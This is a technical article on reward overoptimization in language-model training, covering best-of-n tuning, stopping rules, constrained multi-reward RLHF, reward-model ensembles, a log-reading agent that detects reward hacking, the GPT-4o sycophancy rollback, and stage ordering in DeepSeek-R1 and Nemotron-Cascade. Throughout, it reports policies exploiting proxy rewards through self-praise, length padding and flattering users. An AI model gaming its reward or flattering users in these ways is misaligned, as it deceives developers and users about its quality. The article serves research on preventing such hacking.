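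One such sample can be used to evaluate many values of n. Suppose four outputs, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, have true rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Their average, 0.475, is the result for n = 1. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. Selecting the output with the higher proxy reward from each pair gives a true reward of 0.5 once, 0.9 twice and 0.4 three times, for an average of 0.583. The same calculation gives 0.525 for n = 3 and 0.4 for n = 4, so the best choice is n = 2.

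For large n, the estimate depends mostly on a few outputs. With 1,000 scored outputs and n = 100, the 20 with the highest proxy rewards determine about 88% of the result. Those 20 therefore need reliable true scores, and they are also the outputs most likely to exploit the proxy.

A search can safely stop at the first peak in average true reward if that average changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this condition holds for any true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose an output's true reward is 1 if its proxy reward ranks between the 30th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is 0.60 at n = 1, 0.72 at n = 2, 0.07 at n = 30 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The condition does hold if outputs' true reward changes direction at most once as their proxy reward increases.

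HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one at random, with weights that favor high proxy rewards, so a developer can reduce the optimization pressure without changing n. *Best-of-Poisson* picks the number of samples at random. This allows very small KL budgets, whereas ordinary best-of-n jumps from 0 nats at n = 1 to about 0.19 at n = 2. For proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson uses at most 0.007 nats more than the ideal policy with the same average proxy reward.

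### Stopping with only a bound on the error

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward. They studied small simulated decision problems, such as moving around a grid. They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The points for all possible policies form a shape with flat faces.

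In this picture, a reward is an arrow, and moving a policy in the arrow's direction increases that reward fastest. If the arrows for the proxy and true rewards are less than 90° apart, moving along the proxy's arrow increases both rewards. But once the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can only move along that face. This may still increase the proxy reward, but if the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's arrow, the true reward falls.

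The stopping rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training stops when the direction of movement is more than 90° − θ from the direction of the proxy reward. Until then, training does not reduce any possible true reward within the bound.

For example, suppose the true reward points 40° to the left of the proxy, and a face forces the policy to move 60° to the right of the proxy. The policy then moves at 100° to the true reward, so true reward falls. With a bound of 40°, the rule stops training because 60° is more than 90° − 40° = 50°. It would also stop if the face turned the policy 60° to the left, even though continuing would help because that direction is only 20° from the true reward. The rule has to allow for both cases because the bound gives only the size of the error, not its direction.

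Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimization without the stopping rule eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of experiments. The rule provably avoids such a drop if the assumed bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward is correct. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, training stops long before the true reward peaks. A developer who can't measure the true reward will find it hard to justify any particular angle. The rule is also difficult to apply to language models, which have far too many states and actions for anyone to compute the shape it relies on.

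### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues used their planted biases to test an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. The agent, a language model with tools for reading and analyzing data, sees the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores at each step, but not the scores without the planted bonus. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows the search to the steps where the feature begins to spread.

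| Task and planted bias | Reference onset | Range across thresholds | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

The agent found hacking in all six runs. Its errors in estimating the onset add up to 120 steps. The layout bias accounts for 82 of these, and its onset is uncertain because it spread gradually. Four estimates fall within the reference range, and the other two miss it by 5 and 6 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers and their written reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores didn't help. The agent cost about five cents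 per run.

The agent works best when it examines enough steps in the middle of a run. In an early trial with a different model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the hacking but placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116. The agent can also find the right onset but misidentify the exploit. One version placed the onset of self-praise in the health task within one step of the reference but described the exploit as a formatting template.

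The agent runs without the true reward, although Wang and colleagues needed the separate scores to check its accuracy. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Each run also had only one planted bias, and the agent read the complete log after training ended. The agent can therefore help a developer choose an earlier checkpoint, but Wang and colleagues haven't shown that it can stop a run in time.

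## Weighting several rewards in one training run

Developers usually want a model to do several things well, so they train it on a sum of rewards with fixed weights. The weights are hard to choose because the rewards stop being useful after different amounts of optimization. For example, no single stopping point suits both of the hypothetical rewards that peaked at 2.25 and 9 nats under best-of-n.

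*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identified this problem and noted that, as a result, the best weights depend on how long training lasts. A high weight on a fragile reward may work well in a short run but do damage in a long one. The total reward also doesn't show which component caused a change, and some components, such as safety and helpfulness, can conflict.

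### A proxy point for each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches the real reply, counting synonyms as matches. The other reward was 1 if a classifier found that the reply had the same intent as the real one, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. The true reward was the average of six automatic measures, three of word overlap with the real reply and three of variety in the text.

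They first trained five policies on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, which gave a proxy point for each reward.

But optimizing one reward also changes the other, so they used the same ten runs to fit a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards together, leaving out regions with few measurements. The surface's highest point differed from the pair of proxy points found separately. It was a prediction, since no single run had reached it. The highest point stayed in the same region with 5 evaluations per run instead of 20, so about 50 evaluations in total were enough to find it roughly.

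### Weights that change during training

The constrained method replaces fixed weights with weights that respond to the policy's current scores. In its best-performing version, the policy should

minimize KL, subject to: average of reward i = θᵢ for every reward i

where θᵢ is the threshold for reward i, set at its proxy point. The main runs used 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. The objective treats KL as a resource to spend sparingly, and the thresholds keep the policy from simply staying where it started.

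Each reward has a *Lagrange multiplier*, μᵢ, a number that determines its weight. In simplified form, training updates it after each batch by

new μᵢ = old μᵢ + η × (θᵢ − average of reward i)

where η is a step size. Moskovitz and colleagues then convert the multiplier into a weight. If the constraint is an equality, as above, the weight is tanh(μ), which lies between −1 and 1. If the constraint is an inequality, which only requires the reward to be *at least* θᵢ, the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which lies between 0 and 1.

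Suppose η is 5 and the multiplier for intent starts at 0. One update has these effects:

| Average intent score | Change in μ | New weight, inequality | New weight, equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, below the threshold | 5 × 0.04 = +0.2 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0 → 0.20 |
| 0.52, above the threshold | 5 × (−0.04) = −0.2 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0 → −0.20 |

When a reward's weight falls, the weight on staying close to the reference policy rises by the same amount.

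The two kinds of constraint differ mainly above the threshold. Under an inequality constraint, the weight can shrink toward zero but never becomes negative, so training stops pushing the reward up, though the reward may keep rising as a side effect of optimizing the others. An equality constraint allows a negative weight, which pushes the reward back down. In the experiments, the inequality version drifted past the proxy point for intent, while the equality version stayed close to both thresholds and finished with a slightly higher evaluation score.

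Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights. The team used ten trial runs to pick the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points, so each side had the same preparation. A third version, which maximized both rewards and capped them at their thresholds, did worse than the other two, probably because the objective and the caps conflicted and made the weights swing back and forth.

### How sensitive the method was

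Moving both thresholds by 10% in either direction lowered the final evaluation score. With lower thresholds, the score rose faster at first but leveled off lower. The early rise was faster because the policy met the thresholds early and could return toward the reference policy. With higher thresholds, training gave too little weight to KL and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the joint surface also worked better than those found separately.

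To test whether the method depends on training length, Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long without retuning. The equality version was more stable than PPO with fixed weights, but in one of its three runs, the METEOR score fell below the threshold after about twice the normal training length, and the evaluation score dropped too.

Finding the thresholds took ten extra runs, so the team also tried to find them during a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs only the evaluation score at each point it tries:

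1. Start with three pairs of thresholds near the untrained model's own scores.
2. Train the policy toward each pair and measure its evaluation score.
3. Replace the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two.
4. Repeat, taking longer or shorter jumps depending on the results.

This search reached a strong evaluation score in one run of 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million steps for ten preliminary runs and a final run of the standard length. But the search can settle on a pair that is better than those near it but not the best overall, as it did in at least one run. The range of achievable pairs was also small, so the starting pairs may already have included a reasonable one.

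It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. The main experiments used two rewards and one small model. Moskovitz and colleagues chose an evaluation score that would fall when either reward rose too high, not one that reflected human judgment. In one dialogue, a doctor told a patient with a sore throat that an examination was needed, and the models had to write the patient's answer. "What's the matter? You're always so busy" scored 0.64, and an answer beginning "What's wrong with your food?" scored 0.67. The researchers also tried adding a third reward, BLEU, and the single-run search again beat fixed weights, using one-third of the training steps. But BLEU was already one of the six measures in the evaluation score, so this is a weak test of overoptimization.

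The theory behind the multipliers guarantees only that the *average* policy over the whole run approaches a solution, not that the final one does. An intent score that swings between 0.38 and 0.58 can average 0.48 without ever settling there. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that nobody can average a large model's parameters in the way this guarantee requires, and instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while a measure of harm exceeds its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that the final policy converges. Its thresholds are minimum standards that the policy must meet, whereas proxy points mark where a reward should stop increasing.

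### A test with a learned reward model

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested the equality version on a 7-billion-parameter policy with a learned reward model. The proxy reward models ranged from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. The team ran ordinary PPO several times, noted where the gold reward began to fall in each run, and used the most cautious of these points as the threshold.

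The constraint held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Policies with the same average proxy score can differ in quality, so a policy can stay at the threshold while flawed answers gradually replace good ones that earned the same score. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably.

This result only partly tests the method, because there was only one reward and so no components to balance. The paper was also promoting a rival method, and it changed how the multiplier is converted into a weight. The result still weakens the case for using proxy points as thresholds. For GPT-2, the KL objective may have done more to keep the policy in place, since the policies moved less than 2 nats even without a KL penalty.

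### Normalizing each reward separately

The constrained method needs some access to the true reward. Two recent methods reweight the rewards using only the training scores, to help the model learn all the rewards faster.

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards and then normalize the total within each group of outputs. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose a policy writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the answers scores of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives them the same scores, although the better answer now earns both points. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so the scores in the second case become −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the scores across the batch to keep their size stable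 as the number of rewards grows.

GDPO improved moderately on GRPO. In five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to use software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Another small model was trained on math with rewards for correctness and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. Its correctness started to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept improving with GDPO.

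With both methods, the weights did not have the expected effect when one reward was much easier to earn. In that math run, both methods reached nearly the full length reward in about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first. When Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight reached 0.25.

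A conditional reward worked better. It gave the length reward only if the answer was also correct, so the policy could no longer earn points for short wrong answers.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
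| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the untrained model's accuracy. With this reward, changes in weight also had more predictable effects. However, the condition depends on the correctness check, so if the policy learns to get wrong answers past that check, those answers can earn both rewards.

### Weights that follow learning progress

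Policies learn some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every output scores well on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but they still affect training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, lower the weight of such rewards automatically. For each reward they calculate the relative spread of its scores in the batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A reward's weight is its share of the total:

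weight of reward k = relative spread of k / sum of the relative spreads

They illustrate the problem with four outputs. The policy has nearly mastered one reward, so its scores are close to 1 and differ only by noise. It is just starting to learn the other, and only the first output has earned anything, 0.04 points. These numbers fit their example, with the four outputs treated as the whole batch:

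| Output | Nearly mastered reward | New reward | GRPO score, equal weights | GRPO score, SAW weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, noise cancels the first output's progress, and training reinforces the second output for no good reason. SAW instead weights the rewards by their relative spreads, which are about 0.02 for the mastered reward and 1.73 for the new one. The new reward therefore gets 99% of the weight, and the first output ranks higher.

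Normalizing each reward separately can make this problem worse. GDPO rescales each reward's scores to the same spread, so differences of 0.05 in a reward the model has already mastered can count nearly as much as real progress on another. He et al. therefore also apply their weights after GDPO's normalization.

The measured gains are small. On a test of tool use, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.55% to 33.53% with GRPO and from 33.82% to 34.02% with GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.08 percentage points with GRPO and 1.04 with GDPO. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, which reduces noise in the test but not the variation between training runs. On summaries, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO. The same language model judged the summaries in training and in the evaluation, so overoptimization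 would not show up in this result. SAW adds less than 3% to the time per step.

Adding a constant to a reward also changes the weights. If a reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its relative spread is 1. Adding 3 points to every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged but lowers the relative spread to 0.14. He et al. have to make such a shift when scores can be negative, as with the correctness reward in the tool-use task.

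### Could SAW strengthen an exploit?

SAW's formula suggests that it could. This is an inference, since He and colleagues tested only rewards that they wanted the policy to learn. Suppose a run has a task reward, which half the outputs earn, and a flawed bonus, which outputs earn only by using an exploit. Both pay 0 or 1. If a share p of outputs earns a reward, its relative spread is √((1 − p)/p), so the task reward's spread is 1 and the bonus gets these weights:

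| Share of outputs with the exploit | Relative spread of the bonus | Weight of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 91% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 25% |

SAW would give the bonus most of the weight while the exploit is rare and reduce that weight only after the exploit has spread. A developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but a bonus with a tenth of the task reward's priority would still get about half the weight when 1% of outputs used the exploit.

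Other exploits might have the opposite effect. If all the answers grew longer together and a length-biased reward model scored them all higher, the mean would rise while the spread stayed about the same, so SAW would lower the weight of the exploited reward. Relative spread measures how much outputs differ on a reward, not whether the higher-scoring ones are better, so a developer who uses it still needs a separate check on quality.

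### Combining several estimates of one quality

Developers can also combine several reward models that all estimate the same quality, forming an *ensemble*, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds:

- The mean is the ordinary average.
- The worst-case score is the lowest of the five.
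- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, so disagreement costs points.

Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4. The worst-case score is 2, and with a multiple of 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. An answer that all five models score at 3 gets 3 under every rule. The two answers therefore tie under the mean, but the one the models agree on scores higher under the other two rules.

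In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, neither of these cautious rules led to overoptimization, even with a quarter of the preference labels flipped. Using the ensemble's mean did lead to overoptimization when labels were flipped. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. An ensemble can therefore make a weaker KL penalty safe.

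Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much reward models' mistakes differ. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and made five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and model size. These 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time on two tasks, summarizing posts and helping users.

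Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to share errors, so ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better. Even the models in these ensembles shared flaws that the policies exploited. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and policies trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models in each ensemble had all learned from the same human comparisons, and changing the random seed can't remove a pattern in that data.

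Combining scores also requires a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. One model might score two answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 11 and 12. The difference is the same, but a rule that takes the lowest score would always use the first model's. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps each pair's scores centered near zero.

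Later results with ensembles are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* used ensembles of four reward models and found that overoptimization often still occurred. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, answers approached the maximum length, as they did with a single reward model. The worst-case rule did better in a separate test rated by GPT-4o rather than people. Between steps 79 and 158, its Elo rating fell from 1,202 to 1,195, while that of ordinary PPO fell from 1,182 to 1,164.

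Running several reward models takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less, such as one shared model with several scoring layers, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. Sharing more of the model saves computation but may lead to more shared errors.

### Rewards that level off

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists bounding and reshaping the reward among the remedies for overoptimization. One way to do this is to pass each component through a curve that flattens at high scores, so that the policy gains little by pushing it further. For example, with a threshold θ, a developer could replace each score r with

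1 / (1 + e^(−(r − θ)))

Suppose answer A scores 4 points above the threshold on one reward and 2 points below it on another, while answer B scores 1 point above on the first reward and 0.5 points above on the second. If the raw scores are added, A ranks higher, 2 to 1.5. After the transformation, B ranks higher, 1.35 to 1.10, because an extreme score on one reward can no longer make up for a poor score on the other.

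With a single reward, the same curve can have little effect. It doesn't change the order of the outputs, so best-of-n still picks the same one. GRPO can also undo much of the flattening, because it rescales small differences within a group. If a group has two outputs, 3 and 4 points above the threshold, their transformed scores are 0.95 and 0.98, but GRPO still gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. A hard cap at the threshold avoids this, because both outputs then get the same score and an advantage of zero.

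Moskovitz and colleagues tested a related idea, a reward that subtracts the squared distance from each threshold. It did worse than their two best constrained versions, possibly because it applies a target meant for the average to each individual output. Each reply's intent score is either 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, a reply with the right intent loses 0.52² = 0.27 points and one with the wrong intent loses 0.48² = 0.23, so this part of the reward slightly favors the wrong intent. The constrained versions compare the threshold with the average score, which is 0.48 when 48% of replies have the right intent.

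### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

Adding a reward can change a model's behavior even if the existing rewards stay the same. Suppose a developer adds a reward with a weight of 0.25 to a main reward with a weight of 1. The main reward's share of the total weight falls from 100% to 80%. If the two rewards' scores vary by similar amounts, the main reward also has less influence on training, and a weakness it had suppressed may reappear.

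OpenAI described a similar problem with its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative about quality, since a user may give one to an answer that is merely pleasant. In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused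 too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The new reward was one of several changes. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment, which also mentions changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes.

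## Ordering rewards across training stages

A developer can optimize several rewards one after another instead of weighting them in a single run. Some rewards withstand more optimization than others, so a natural plan is to train at length on the durable ones (usually verifiable rewards), then briefly on the fragile ones (usually models of human preference).

When rewards peak after different amounts of optimization, no single stopping point in a joint run suits them all. Separate stages let each reward have its own training length, so training on a fragile reward can be kept short.

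The case for putting the fragile reward last rests on three further arguments. A long later stage can reverse what a short early one achieved, as when Olmo 3's reinforcement learning erased DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. An exploit that the policy learns early also remains available in every later stage. Finally, mistakes in the last stage are easier to undo, because the developer can return to the checkpoint before it, whereas a flaw from the first stage may require repeating every stage.

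On the other hand, no later training corrects what the last stage breaks, and the durable stages may work better on a policy that has already had preference training. *What Broke & Why* recommends the reverse order, with imitation of good answers first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on outcomes. It argues that a model that can't yet produce a well-formed attempt gets the same score every time, usually zero, and so learns nothing. This is a good reason to put imitation before reinforcement learning, but a weaker reason to put preference tuning before it.

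### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards in the last 400 steps

The clearest case for the plan is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two reasoning models from the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards for correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1-Zero because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale runs, and because retraining them takes computation and complicates the process.

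R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weaker at writing and open questions. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek therefore used four stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to tasks that rules can grade.
3. Fine-tune on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning solutions, mostly sampled from the stage 2 model.
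4. Apply reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek added preference rewards and general instructions only in the last 400 of the second reinforcement learning stage's 1,700 steps. It writes that more steps with these rewards "may lead to reward hacking". The step limit probably did more than the KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting. In the first stage, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of those settings.

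DeepSeek had already taken precautions with the helpfulness reward model. It trained the model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with preferred and rejected answers of similar length overall. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. The policy still exploited the reward model, and a figure in the paper's supplement shows the reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

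DeepSeek attributes the fall to biases in the reward model. But Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, and the same curves could appear if the policy lost coding skill while it learned to write more helpful answers. An independent rating of helpfulness would show whether the preference reward had failed to make answers more helpful. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left math scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores, even though the model didn't exploit the reward.

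DeepSeek's experience is therefore good evidence for keeping preference training short. It is weaker evidence for putting that training last, because the company doesn't report a run with the stages reversed.

### Nemotron-Cascade: preference training first

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, put preference training first and ran it for about 800 steps without a KL penalty. They trained Nvidia models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and followed preference training with stages for precise instructions, math, programming contests and software repair. These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before it answers:

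| After this stage | Arena-Hard (chat) | IFEval (precise instructions) | AIME 2025 (math) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| Human preferences | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Precise instructions | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Math | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 |

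Preference training raised the programming score by 10.6 points, more than the programming stage did, even though the preference prompts included no math or programming contest problems. Unlike Arena-Hard, whose LLM judge may share the reward model's biases, the programming benchmark is scored with test cases, so the gain there can't come from a judge's preferences.

Wang and colleagues attribute it to response length. Their fine-tuned models repeated themselves and often ran out of tokens. With a limit of 32,000, small and medium-sized models left 15% to 20% of their AIME answers unfinished. Preference training made the reasoning shorter and less repetitive, so more of it fit within the limit. It also gave the math stage a better starting point, and that stage then needed fewer steps.

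Wang and colleagues also wanted to train general skills before specialized ones, so that broad training would not overwrite specialized abilities. Forgetting was limited in any case, as the model kept 14.1 of the 18.2 points it had gained on Arena-Hard. They argue that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than fine-tuning because the policy generates its own training data, and old behavior keeps appearing in that data as long as it still earns reward.

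Part of the chat gain survived because the preference reward came back in the next stage. A rule that checks only the word limit gives a badly written summary full marks if it is short enough, and in early experiments such rules lowered chat quality. For the models that always reason, Wang and colleagues therefore used this reward:

reward = 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−z)) if the answer follows every instruction, and 0 otherwise

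Here z is the reward model's score after normalization within the group. An answer of average quality that follows the instructions earns 1.5, and a better one earns up to 2. If an answer breaks an instruction, higher quality adds nothing to its reward.

In an early version, the team put math and programming before preference training, but they dropped this order after finding that math training worked better from a preference-trained model. For a model that can answer with or without reasoning, reversing the order of preference training and training on precise instructions gave "much worse results". They report no scores for either reversal, so the size of the difference is unknown.

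### How Nvidia's reward model lasted 800 steps

The preference reward in *Nemotron-Cascade* was also less fragile than most. The reward model had 72 billion parameters, five to nine times as many as the policies. In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter policy, a reward model of the same size encouraged longer answers, and the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. With rewards limited to a fixed range and the loss averaged differently, it came at step 950. By then the Arena-Hard score had risen from 46.6 to 50.8. But a version of the score that discounts length and formatting was 45.8 at step 950, below its high of 46.6 in a run that stopped at step 550.

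Wang and colleagues also restricted where the reward applied. They used only prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They removed math and programming contest problems because they considered the reward model's scores less reliable than rules or tests for these problems. When they left the math prompts in, the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%.

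DeepSeek's reward model had the same architecture as its policy, so it had no such advantage in size. That may be one reason DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps while Nvidia continued for 800, though the two companies also used different data and training settings.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: order as a way to limit interference

In the successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues moved precise instructions to the front and preference training to the middle:

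| Stage, in order | Grader | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Rules | 180 |
| Science questions, tool use and structured output | Known answers or rules | 70 |
| Distillation | Earlier checkpoints of the same model | 40–50 |
| Human preferences | Reward model that reasons before scoring | 30 |
| Long documents | LLM judge | 30 |
| Programming contests | Test cases | Not reported |
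| Software repair | LLM judge, then test cases | 40–50 with the judge |

The team looked for the order in which stages damage each other least while the most important skills are still fully trained. The resulting order doesn't follow how much optimization each reward withstands. Both stages with an LLM judge come after several stages with verifiable rewards, and test cases return at the end. The team writes that the best order depends on how a particular model behaves.

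This rule explains why the second version moved instruction training before preference training. In the first version, *Nemotron-Cascade*, preference training had cut the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score by 20.8 points, so instruction training had to come afterwards to recover the loss. Wang and colleagues suggested that a large reward model that reasons before scoring might avoid this conflict. The second version used one with 235 billion parameters, and preference training then had a negligible effect on instruction following. Instruction training still hurt chat quality, so it made sense to put it first and use preference training to restore chat quality.

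Yang and colleagues used a KL penalty in the preference stage to protect the model's other skills, and they don't mention reward hacking as a reason for it. They also limited the stage by adjusting rewards for length and giving a brevity bonus only to answers of sufficient quality. They trained only with reasoning turned on, because adding answers without reasoning lowered instruction following too much for the model to recover fully.

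The preference reward could probably have withstood more than 30 steps of training. In the team's separate 160-step run, creative writing was still improving at the end, though the score on hard prompts had dropped slightly. Distillation had already produced much of the improvement in chat before the actual preference stage began, which may explain why 30 steps were enough.

Grading also takes a lot of compute. The reward model, which is very large, compared every pair of answers to a prompt. With 16 answers per prompt there are 120 pairs, so a batch of 128 prompts needs 15,360 comparisons at every step. In the programming stage, checking the 2,048 programs from one step took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. Mixing tasks with such different graders and answer lengths leaves processors idle until the slowest tasks finish. This is a reason to separate the stages or group similar tasks, but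 it doesn't determine which stage comes first.

### Distilling the best checkpoint for each skill

Even in a good order, some skills decline as others improve. Yang and colleagues recover them with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model being trained, the student, learns from earlier versions of itself. The student writes an answer, and a teacher suited to that type of prompt evaluates each token:

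token reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the token's reward is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. If the teacher gives another token 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the reward is ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. Training then makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

The team used three teachers that all came from the same fine-tuned model. The math teacher was that model before any reinforcement learning, because it was already strong at math. The chat teacher was a copy trained on human preferences. The third was a checkpoint taken after the first two reinforcement learning stages.

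A developer can stop training on each reward at its own best point and then combine the results. If one reward works best for 50 steps and another for 300, the developer can train two copies of a model, keep the first copy's checkpoint at step 50 and the second's at step 300, and distill both into one student. This avoids running either reward past its peak and keeps one stage from damaging the other's result before the two are combined. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the best stopping point for math was step zero, before any training on the reward.

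The token reward also has an upper limit. Its average over the student's own tokens is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it peaks at zero, when the two agree. A student can't keep raising its score by moving past the teacher, as a policy can with a reward model. But it can copy the teacher's flaws. If the evaluation used to select the teacher shares a bias with the reward used to train it, distillation passes the exploit on to the student.

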